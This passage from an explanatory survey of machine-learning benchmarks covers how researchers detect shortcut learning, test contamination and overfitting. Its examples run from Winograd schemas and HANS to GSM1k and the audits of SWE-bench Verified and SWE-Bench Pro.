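A baseline's success doesn't prove that capable systems succeed in the same way. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person from examples that contain giveaway clues. A person who sees only half of each example has to rely on the clues, but may still learn to do the task properly if shown the whole example.

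They tested this with RoBERTa, a language model they trained on SNLI in the usual way. It labelled 91% of the test questions correctly when given both sentences and 70% when given only the hypothesis. They then selected questions that a simple system had got right, either from the hypothesis alone or by treating the two sentences as an unordered collection of words. For 300 of these, they rewrote the premise to change the correct label and left the hypothesis as it was.

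In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a lush green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the hypothesis is true. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would give the same answer to both versions.

RoBERTa mostly followed the new premise. For five of the six possible changes of label, it answered 76–90% of the edited questions correctly, but it managed only 42% when the correct label changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger edited another 300 questions from a related task, in which new information makes a hypothesis more or less likely, and RoBERTa got about three quarters of those right. In some cases it stayed confident in the old answer, so the clues still had some influence. Srikanth and Rudinger describe partial-input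 baselines as "agnostic warning signs", which show only that a model might be ignoring the context.

The chest X-ray study by Lotfinia and colleagues shows how much models can differ on a single benchmark. They replaced each X-ray with one from another patient, whose status on the condition in question was either the same as the original patient's or different. LLaVA-Med, one of the five multimodal systems, answered "Yes" whatever X-ray it was given. Mistral Small 4 changed 15.0% of its correct answers when the new patient's status was different and 13.6% when it was the same, so its changes had little to do with the condition.

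The other three did respond to it, changing between 48% and 54% of their correct answers when the right answer had changed and between 22% and 26% when it had not. The text-only model's score of 55.3% raised the same doubt about all five systems, but only the swapped images could show which systems it applied to. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) uses a similar method to test models that look for the mistake in an agent's failed run. It moves a clue within the record but leaves the mistake in place.

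## Experiments that change the question and keep the ability it needs

To tell which systems used the X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues had to swap the images and check how the answers changed. The same method works for other kinds of test. The experimenter alters questions so that a suspected shortcut fails but anyone with the intended ability can still answer them, then compares a system's scores on the original and altered versions. A partial-input baseline can show that a benchmark is exploitable, and this kind of experiment can show whether a particular system exploited it.

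An alteration can remove a cue or reverse it. In the imaginary two-choice benchmark from the first section, a system that solved half of the questions and followed an irrelevant cue on the rest fell from 90% to 75% once the cue became useless. If the cue always points to the wrong answer, that system scores 50%, and a system that reads only the cue scores 0%. Reversing the cue gives clearer evidence, because a system that finds the altered questions too hard can still get half of them right by guessing, so a score far below half means that something in the questions is leading it to wrong answers.

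### Winograd schemas

In 2010, Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the best-known test built on this principle as a replacement for the Turing test. He objected that a machine taking a Turing test has to pretend to be someone else, and that jokes and evasions can pass for conversation. In *On Our Best Behavior*, a 2013 award lecture, he asked for questions that a program could not answer with "cheap tricks". One of his examples was whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. A person can work out that its legs are too short for the hedges. A program can get the same answer by assuming that anything it has no record of is impossible, but the same assumption would presumably lead it to say, wrongly, that a gazelle couldn't run one either.

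Levesque's own questions were about pronouns. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces them to a pair of sentences in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis. The first is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", where "they" means the councilmen. The second replaces "feared" with "advocated", and "they" then means the demonstrators. Since nothing else differs, that word must be what changes the reader's interpretation. People seem to use what they know about councils, demonstrations and permits to decide who "they" are.

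A Winograd schema is a pair of this kind, and the test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random. Any method that ignores the word that changes, such as "choose the noun mentioned last", is right for one sentence of every pair and wrong for the other, so it scores 50% on average.

A program might still use that word without understanding the sentence, so Levesque excluded pairs that a program could answer from simple facts about words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" is too easy, because pills can't be pregnant. He also excluded a sentence in which a racecar zooms by a school bus "because it was going so fast", since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together in text. The remaining questions were supposed to be "Google-proof".

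Such pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, managed about three an hour, and researchers usually report scores on a collection of only 273 sentences.

The only contest took place in July 2016, with a prize of $25,000. Six systems entered, and the organisers first gave them 60 pronoun questions drawn from existing texts. The best system got 58% right, not much better than chance, so the contest never reached the schemas. The 60 questions did not come in pairs, so the 58% is not directly comparable with later scores.

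Those scores rose quickly. In 2018, a combination of language models reached 63.7% on the 273 sentences. A version of BERT reached 72.5% in May 2019, and a version of RoBERTa reached 90.1% that November. The RoBERTa model had been trained on WinoGrande, a set of about 40,000 similar sentences written by online workers.

### The dispute over the 90%

In February 2011, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis by email that engineers would "seek clever tricks" for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding.

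In *Back to Square One* (2021), Elazar, Zhang and colleagues argued that much of the progress was an illusion. They first changed the scoring to give a point only if a system answered both sentences of a pair correctly, which lowers the expected score for guessing from 50% to 25%. A RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs.

That drop is weaker evidence than it looks. The model got 28 of the 272 sentences wrong and failed 28 of the 136 pairs, so in each failed pair it got exactly one sentence right, choosing the same noun both times despite the changed word. But 28 errors scattered at random would typically fall in 26 or 27 different pairs, so almost any model with this many errors would have lost about ten points. In the other 108 pairs, the model changed its answer correctly when the word changed.

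Word associations explain little of the model's score either. Earlier researchers had found 37 sentences that anyone could solve by association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the speaker has to get "it" repaired. The answer is easy to guess because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees. Without such sentences, the model still scored 89.5%. But it also got 40% of the pairs right after Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from the text, which suggests that it used subtler clues or had memorized some of the published questions.

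Elazar and colleagues also tested models that had no training on this kind of question. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differs between the two sentences of a pair, and asked which of the two words fitted, for example whether a trophy that doesn't fit into a suitcase is too "large" or too "small". On WinoGrande, the best of six models got 20.8% of the pairs right, which is below chance. A model can score this low by preferring the same word in both sentences of a pair, because it then gets the pair wrong. They concluded that trained models had learned most of their skill from the tens of thousands of training sentences, and that nobody could learn common sense in general that way, because there are too many facts to cover.

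The conclusion depends on which set of sentences one trusts. On the original schemas, the same model got 57.6% of the pairs right without special training. Elazar and colleagues preferred WinoGrande because it has fewer giveaway clues, but they acknowledged that its sentences are less natural. One begins "I bought a steel property at the same time as my wooden property." OpenAI's GPT-3 had also reached 88.3% on the original schemas in 2020 without training on the task, although the text it learned from included some of the questions.

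Kocijan and colleagues accept that models beat the challenge but argue that it was always a poor test of common sense. Two of them, Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped to create it. They had assumed that a machine would need the same knowledge as a person to work out what a pronoun refers to, which they now call a mistake. The schemas also cover only a small part of common sense. For example, only one requires reasoning about what one person knows of another's beliefs.

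In *Back to Square One*, Elazar and colleagues argue that the 90% overstated how well models handled pronouns. Kocijan and colleagues make a different criticism, that even a perfect score on pronouns, earned without tricks, would have been weak evidence of common sense. Changing one word can expose a system that ignores that word, but it can't show that the ability to use it extends to other tasks.

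### Two experiments from 2019

Two other experiments gave much more lopsided results. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a benchmark that gives a system a claim, a reason for it and two further statements. The system has to choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim, while the other makes it support the opposite claim.

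BERT scored 77% in its best run, compared with 80% for people without training. But the word "not" appeared in only one of the two statements in 64% of the questions, and that statement was the correct answer in 61% of those questions. There were other such clues, and a BERT model that saw only the two statements, without the claim or the reason, scored up to 71%.

The benchmark's design allowed a simple remedy. Niven and Kao negated the claim in each question, which made the other statement the correct one. The table paraphrases one of their examples.

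| | Original question | Changed question |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody is forced to use Google | Nobody is forced to use Google |
| Correct statement | Other search engines do not send users to Google | All other search engines send users to Google |
| Wrong statement | All other search engines send users to Google | Other search engines do not send users to Google |

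With both versions in the test, every word appears equally often in correct and wrong statements. A system that looks only at the statements gives the same answer to both versions and gets exactly one right. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on the balanced set. It averaged 50%, with a best score of 53%, so they concluded that it had learned nothing about understanding arguments. Some of the negated arguments may be harder to follow, and Niven and Kao give human scores only for the original questions. But BERT scored 71% without any argument to judge, so its use of the shortcut is a much more likely explanation for the low score on the balanced set.

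*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) uses questions where a cue that usually works in MultiNLI, one of the natural language inference benchmarks described earlier, gives the wrong answer. When every word of the second sentence in a MultiNLI pair also appears in the first, the second usually follows from the first. Among the training questions, it follows in 2,158 such pairs and doesn't in 261. A system can therefore use the shared words alone to conclude correctly from "The judge was paid by the actor" that the actor paid the judge. But the same method would lead it to conclude this from "The actor was paid by the judge" too, which is wrong.

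McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 sentence pairs with this kind of overlap and called the set HANS. In half of the pairs, the second sentence follows from the first. They tested four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, which got 84% of MultiNLI's test questions right. On HANS, all four were almost always right when the second sentence followed. When it didn't, they were right less than 10% of the time in most categories, where random guessing would have been right 50% of the time. BERT scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

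The researchers then added 30,000 examples of the same types to the training data, which increased it by about 8%. The retrained models generally did very well on HANS, apart from one that had no access to word order. So most of the models could have learned to use word order, but the original training questions did little to require it. What the retrained models learned didn't always carry over to sentence types missing from the extra examples.

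Both results concern models from 2019 and earlier that learned each task from one particular dataset. They are good evidence about those models and datasets, but not about language models in general.

### Arithmetic with new names and numbers

Changing the names and numbers in a word problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it. A problem about Anna's 12 apples can become one about Omar's 17. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and produced 50 new versions of each. They tested 25 models, found consistently lower scores on the new versions, and suggested that language models were limited in logical reasoning. The drop could also be a sign of contamination, because a model that had seen the published problems in training would do worse on new versions.

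*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 20 of the models and found a statistically significant drop in only eight. The original set has just 100 questions, so if a model solves problems of this kind 80% of the time, chance can easily move its score on the set by 4 points in either direction. The 5,000 new problems help less than 5,000 independent problems would, because they come from the same 100 templates, some harder than others. Długosz and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that gives each template its own difficulty.

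Długosz and colleagues also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the old ones, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had written that the range did not increase significantly. After they corrected for the size of the numbers, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models. One of the eight, Microsoft's phi-2, did worse on the new problems when it worked in ordinary language but not when it wrote a short program for a computer to run. It could apparently work out how to solve the problems but made mistakes in the arithmetic.

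Even after this criticism, there is some evidence that the effect is real. Eight of 20 models had significant results, while chance alone would produce about one at a 5% threshold. A drop that isn't significant may also be real but too small to detect with 100 templates. For two models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data. But their results undermine the claim that language models in general fail when the names and numbers change. The fact that all 25 models did worse is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they all answered the same questions, and every score should fall if the new versions are slightly harder.

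All of these models are old, and those in the repeat experiment have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so neither study shows how current models perform on questions changed this way. The closest evidence comes from a benchmark of simple questions that Google researchers published in November 2026.

### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. Some use text alone and others include pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form 136 families of four. In each family, three questions are variants of the first, with changes to its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam'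 Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

The researchers tested 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family, the same five averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra highest at 92.4%. All five solved every family in at least one of four tries, so they seem to have the necessary abilities but don't use them every time.

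Consistent scoring lowers any score below 100%, just as paired scoring did for RoBERTa. A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random gets four answers in a row right only 0.97⁴ of the time, or about 89%, even if the four questions are identical. The fall from about 97% to 86% therefore doesn't measure the share of answers that came from shortcuts.

The 85.8% also combines two kinds of inconsistency. A model may answer the same question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next, or it may consistently get one version right and another wrong. Only the second would suggest that the model relies on a detail of the wording or layout. To find a shortcut, one would have to check whether models fail more often on variants than on repeats of the same question.

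For each family, the researchers also chose a starting question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, so the scores are probably lower than they would be on a random sample of easy questions. This suits the benchmark's purpose of finding out how reliable models are at their worst.

Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. Changing the names and numbers in a question is therefore unlikely to cause today's leading models much trouble, although the benchmark has only 12 questions on basic arithmetic.

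### When the changed question is harder

The main objection to all these experiments is that a changed question may be ambiguous or harder than the original, in which case even a system that uses no shortcut would lose points. The larger numbers in *GSM-Symbolic*, for example, may make the questions harder. A drop in the score alone is therefore not enough to identify the cause.

One control is to give the changed questions to people. McCoy and colleagues did this with part of HANS. Three linguists got 97% right, so the questions have clear answers. Online workers got 76%, compared with the 92% an earlier study reported for MultiNLI, so HANS is harder for people too. But the workers did about equally well whether the second sentence followed from the first (75%) or not (77%). The models failed on only one of these two kinds of question, which the shortcut explains much better than difficulty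 does.

In *The Sensitivity of Language Models and Humans to Winograd Schema Perturbations*, Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison for Winograd schemas. They altered the sentences in seven ways that don't change the correct answer, such as changing the tense, adding a clause or giving the characters names of the opposite gender. For example, "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him" became a sentence about Lucy and Emma. The table shows how much the changes affected accuracy on average and how often each system, or the majority of three people, gave the same answer as before.

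| | Accuracy on the original sentences | Average change in accuracy | Same answer after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 61.8% | −1.3 points | 81% |
| XLNet | 64.6% | −2.8 points | 75% |
| RoBERTa | 69.8% | −5.2 points | 79% |
| RoBERTa trained on WinoGrande | 88.4% | −1.1 points | 95% |
| People | 97.9% | −3.8 points | 94% |

BERT was less stable than people, although it lost less accuracy. It gave a different answer after 19% of the changes to the questions, while people did so after only 6%. A system that is often close to guessing can change many answers and gain nearly as many points as it loses. When a change should make no difference, the share of answers that stay the same is therefore a better measure than the drop in accuracy. By that measure, the RoBERTa model trained on WinoGrande was as stable as people.

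Abdou and colleagues also checked for ambiguity by having three linguistics students look at the 99 altered sentences that most of the online workers had got wrong. The students judged ten too ambiguous to solve and answered 67 of the other 89 correctly, so most of these errors were the workers' mistakes rather than faults in the questions. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which presents 2,876 questions about images, builds such checks into its design by filtering out ambiguous questions and verifying the answers. It argues that a benchmark should establish that people can solve its questions, independently of how models score.

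People sometimes make errors that would look like a shortcut if a machine made them. *FlowBench* (2026) asks about a scene after an imagined movement. People were right 84% of the time when the movement left the answer unchanged and 68.5% of the time when it changed the answer. When the movement changed which objects were nearer, they scored 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. The researchers rechecked every question that both participants had missed and found no mistakes in the official answers. The same results from a model would therefore not prove that it was ignoring the movement, because it might only have found the movement hard to imagine.

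Human scores are also an imperfect guide to what is hard for a machine. On *FlowBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 85.6% on questions about distances and counts, while people scored 71.3%, though the model and the people answered different subsets of the questions.

A second control avoids this problem by comparing two equally large changes, only one of which makes the shortcut fail. Lotfinia and colleagues had such a control because some of their replacement X-rays came from patients with the same status as the original patient on the condition in question. Even those images caused some errors, so only the additional errors caused by images with a different status show that a model was responding to the condition. For school mathematics, an experimenter could compare published problems with unpublished ones of the same difficulty, and put larger numbers into both. If a model has memorised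 the published problems, its score should drop more on those.

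## New tests built to match old ones

Researchers can also build a new test the same way the original was built, with the same kind of source material, instructions and checks, and then score the same systems on both. A system that has learned only the old questions should do worse on the new ones.

The comparison covers both the level of the scores and the ranking of the systems, and either can change without the other. The level matters to someone deciding whether a system is good enough for a job, while the ranking matters to someone choosing between systems.

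A lower score on the new test doesn't prove that a system was fitted to the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the drop into three parts. Let *S* and *S*′ be a system's accuracy on the old and new tests, and let *D* and *D*′ be the accuracy it would have on an unlimited supply of questions made by each recipe. Then

*S* − *S*′ = (*S* − *D*) + (*D* − *D*′) + (*D*′ − *S*′)

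The gap between a system's scores on the old and new tests has three parts. The first is adaptive overfitting, the gain from tuning a system on one particular set of questions. The second is any difference in difficulty between the tests, which are never built in exactly the same way. The third is luck in drawing the new questions, which can shift the score by about one percentage point either way when there are 10,000 of them.

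Separating the two parts of the drop requires results from many systems. Recent systems have usually been through more rounds of tuning on the old test than early ones, so if tuning explains the drop, their scores should fall more on the new test.

### ImageNet and CIFAR-10

ImageNet is a benchmark in which a system has to assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. CIFAR-10 is a smaller benchmark with tiny images in ten categories. By 2019 researchers had been developing systems on both for almost ten years, and they commonly adjusted those systems based on their test scores.

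Recht and colleagues rebuilt both tests. For ImageNet, they took photographs from Flickr, the image-sharing website the original makers had used, with a similar range of upload dates. They paid online workers to pick out the photographs that showed a given category, and gave them instructions close to the original ones. This produced 10,000 new images for ImageNet, and a similar process produced 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

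Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. By one common measure, the ImageNet drop equaled about five years of progress. But the systems' accuracy rankings stayed nearly the same, as these five ImageNet results show.

| System | Old test | New test | Rank on old test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
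| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |
| Fisher vectors (an older method) | 35.1% | 24.1% | 65 | 65 |

The results on ImageNet lie close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Two systems that scored 60% and 80% on the old test should score about 46% and 69% on the new one, so the gap grows from 20 points to 22. The gap grows even more on CIFAR-10, where the slope is 1.69. The better and mostly later systems therefore lost less, which is the opposite of what heavy tuning would produce. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that tuning could still have caused every system to lose about the same number of points, since a constant loss would not change the slope.

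The researchers think the new images were slightly harder, and they showed how much the choice of images matters. They knew what share of workers had picked each photograph as an example of its category. On a test set made from the photographs picked most often, accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. On a set whose photographs had been picked about as often as the original's, it was 12 points lower. The labels were correct in both sets, and the 14-point difference is about as large as the whole range of accuracy among AlexNet's successors. But even the matched set was harder than the original, so the workers' choices can't have captured everything that made an image difficult.

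The new images were apparently no harder for people, who did about equally well in a small check on the old and new CIFAR-10 images that gave the models most trouble. An accuracy of 83% on ImageNet therefore measures how well a system does on photographs chosen in one particular way, and is a poor basis for claiming that it sees as well as a person.

### 120 contests on Kaggle

Kaggle's contests allow a cleaner comparison, because nobody has to rebuild the test. Kaggle usually splits each hidden test at random into a public part used for the leaderboard and a private part used for the final ranking, so the two should be equally difficult. If contestants have fitted their systems to the public part, their public scores will be higher than their private ones.

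*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 120 contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 contests scored by plain accuracy, the average difference was mostly within two points and was negative about as often as positive. Five contests had larger differences. One had not split its test properly at random, three had a public or private part of about 200 questions or fewer, and one had taken all its data from only seven people.

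These results surprised people because, in theory, reusing a test can inflate scores much more. Blum and Hardt's attack shows that *k* submissions on *n* questions can inflate a score by an amount on the order of √(*k*/*n*). The busiest of these contests had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public questions, which would give about 38 points of inflation if a single attacker had sent them all. The actual public and private scores were almost identical. Another contest, on recognising spoken words, had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public questions, but its best submissions scored about a point *better* on the private part.

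A stricter statistical check found more small gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top tenth of submissions. Some overfitting therefore probably occurred, but its effect was typically less than one point.

Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why reuse did so little harm. Researchers may in effect follow the Ladder by paying attention only to clear improvements. They also choose among a fairly narrow range of systems, built by similar methods from the same training data, and few of those would happen to fit one test set unusually well. Kaggle's contestants also knew that the private part of the test set would decide the winner, which gave them a reason to be careful that a developer advertising a score on a public benchmark doesn't have.

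Roelofs and colleagues chose not to study changes in rank. When hundreds of contestants have nearly the same score, a little luck can move one of them many places, even if nobody has overfitted. Their study is therefore evidence that scores held up on Kaggle, while the evidence on rankings comes from ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

### Hardt's defence of rankings

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder and took part in the Kaggle study, uses such results to defend benchmarks in general in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. He accepts most of the usual criticisms, including that benchmarks invite gaming. Statisticians recommended locking test sets away, but machine-learning researchers put them on the internet. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they drove progress anyway.

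His explanation is that model rankings replicate even though accuracies don't. Popular models rank in largely the same order on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, and the ImageNet order largely holds on many other datasets. Researchers also built ImageNot, a set of noisy web images that is similar to ImageNet in size but otherwise as different as possible. When they trained the main model designs of the ImageNet period on it from scratch, the ranking was the same as on ImageNet. A benchmark meant to show which of two methods is better can therefore do so even if its percentages mean little outside the test.

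The ImageNot researchers trained every design on the same data, and the systems in the ImageNet rankings had also mostly learned from one shared set of images. Any advantage from the data was therefore much the same for all of them and did not change the ranking. Language models learn from different and mostly undisclosed collections of text, so some may be much better prepared for a given test than others.

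### Test questions in the training data

Developers collect much of a model's training text from the web, where benchmarks and their answers are often public. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reviews several ways test questions reach a model. The training text may contain a copy of the test. Developers usually search for exact matches and delete them, but this misses reworded questions. Developers may also train on a dataset that someone else derived from the benchmark.

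To measure the effect on school mathematics, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) built GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that match those in GSM8K, and described it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote these problems from scratch, without help from any language model, whereas *GSM-Symbolic* put new names and numbers into old problems. The writers produced 2,108 problems, and a second group solved each one without seeing the answer. The researchers dropped those where the two answers differed. They also removed some problems so that the answers would be about as large as in GSM8K.

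They checked the match in three ways:

- They showed people four old problems and one new one and paid them for finding the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, when guessing would give 20%.
- People working against the clock solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones in 15 minutes.
- Two language models from before GSM8K's publication, which could not have seen it, did about equally well on both sets. Both were weak, so this check could have missed a small difference.

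Accuracy on the new problems was up to 8% lower. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and the French company Mistral's models did worse on them, as did many little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, did almost as well on the new problems as on the old ones.

Even the models with large drops had some real ability. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Because the drops varied so much between models, two models with the same GSM8K score might differ by several points on new problems.

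The researchers then looked for memorisation by calculating the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test questions. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops in score, but the link was modest and had clear exceptions. The published training data for the Llemma models contained a few of the test questions, yet their scores hardly dropped. Another model had one of the largest drops although it assigned the questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a scoring model, which may have passed on information about the solutions.

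So a model can be overfitted to a benchmark without having been trained on its questions, and training on some of them doesn't always help much. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have collected training data similar to the benchmark, or kept whichever version of a model scored best on it.

The strong models may have avoided a drop in score because their developers removed the test questions from the training data more carefully, or because the models could solve such problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

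### Preparing for the kind of test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argue in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* that comparisons between models can mislead even if no test question leaks. They use the term "training on the test task" for any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to the training text, or choose the mixture of texts that gives the best benchmark results. The researchers regard this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable.

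They studied 56 base models, which are language models before the final training that turns them into assistants. They compared scores on GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, for models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. After they corrected for training computation, the newer models scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K.

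The researchers then gave every model the same extra training before each test, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, the two groups differed by about half a point on each test, which was not statistically significant.

The researchers also gave the extra training only to some of the older models. Those models moved ahead by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, much as the newer models had. When both groups got the training, the lead disappeared again. This shows that practice is enough to produce a lead of that size. It makes it plausible that the newer models got their lead the same way, but doesn't prove it, since their training data is mostly secret.

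Leaked questions would not easily explain the results from two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. In the usual version of these tests, the evaluator calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and counts the most probable one as the model's choice. The model never sees a list of options. The researchers also ran both tests in MMLU's format, with lettered options.

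| Benchmark and format | Lead of the newer models |
|---|---|
| ARC, usual format | 0.1 points |
| ARC, lettered options | 12.0 points |
| HellaSwag, usual format | 1.2 points |
| HellaSwag, lettered options | 11.4 points |
| MMLU, lettered options (its usual format) | 6.8 points |
| MMLU, without lettered options | 0.8 points |

The questions are the same in both formats, so a model that had memorised the answers should have had some advantage in either. The newer models were ahead only when they had to pick a letter. They seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions without knowing more.

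Whether training a model on questions like a benchmark's is a shortcut depends on what people conclude from the score. MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, so skill at picking the letter of a multiple-choice answer is incidental. GSM8K is harder to judge, because training on school mathematics makes a model better at school mathematics, and someone who wants help with homework has no reason to object to that.

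Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same preparation before testing it. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. With equal preparation, three model families that had seemed very different (Pythia, Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5) improved with computation at almost the same rate. The apparent progress since November 2023, relative to the computation used, shrank to about a sixth of its original size.

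Equal preparation is a good way to compare models that people will train further. It is less useful to people who will use a model as released, because a well-prepared model really is better for them. It also requires access to a model's weights or a training service, which outsiders often don't have for the leading commercial models.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks are especially exposed to contamination because so much code is public. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites a 2024 study of two popular sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, in which models did 32% to 62.5% better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar. Problems that are common on the web may also be easier, which could explain part of the gap.

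OpenAI found signs of contamination in SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 without building a matched test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the tasks had slowed progress. It had at least six experienced programmers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts.

They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the code that the description did not mention, such as the function name in the pylint task. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one SymPy task came from a change that fixed three separate problems, but its description covered only one. Models often fixed that problem correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1%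 had various other faults.

The 59.4% is a share of only the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A system that solved every other task and none of those 82 would score about 84%. A system could therefore have reached the record of 80.9% without relying on memory, but could not have scored much higher.

Success on the faulty tasks suggests that a model remembers the original fix. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that someone who has never seen the fix would guess an unstated function name one time in 20, while someone who remembers the fix would get it right nine times in ten. A pass would then be 18 times as likely with memory as without it. A model can sometimes guess a name from the style of the surrounding code, but lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the 31 near-impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Those tasks are worth 6.2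 points, slightly more than the best score had risen over the previous six months.

OpenAI also looked for memorised fixes directly. It used GPT-5 to question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per task, trying different ways to get them to recall details of the fix. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's identification number, reproduced the fix and its exact line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. GPT-5 had the answers and could have given them away in its questions, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for this and then reviewed them by hand.

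OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark after concluding that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Its evidence shows that models had seen some of the tasks and that at least one very probably scored higher as a result. The evidence does not show how much of each model's score came from memory, which a matched set of new tasks could have measured. The ranking may still have been right, since all three models had seen some of the answers and may have gained about equally.

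### SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from the company Scale AI. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, while SWE-bench Verified uses only Python. SWE-Bench Pro is harder than Verified and not matched to it, so a model's lower score on Pro is not a sign of contamination. When OpenAI probed models for memorised material, it found some from Pro too, but much less than from Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

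The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The audit that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation in July 2026 began with an automatic filter that picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code examined each of these, and a researcher made the final decision. Five programmers also reviewed each task separately. The agents and researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the programmers found 249 (34.1%). The faults included unstated requirements, tests that were too strict or too weak, and descriptions that pointed to the wrong behaviour.

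The top system's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. The programmers judged only 482 tasks sound, so at least 105 of the passes were on broken tasks. By the agents' count, at least 56 were. Some of these passes are unsurprising, because a weak test accepts an incomplete fix. But the programmers gave weak tests as the main fault in only about 69 tasks, and the agents in about 30. Even if the system passed all of those, it must also have passed roughly 25 to 35 tasks with other faults.

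Memorisation could explain those passes, but so could good guesses about what the tests checked, or faults less serious than the reviewers thought. Developers have themselves reported signs of memorisation. According to Ganhotra, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 included a note about evidence of memorisation beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic said its own checks had flagged some of the tasks.

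### Whether rankings still hold

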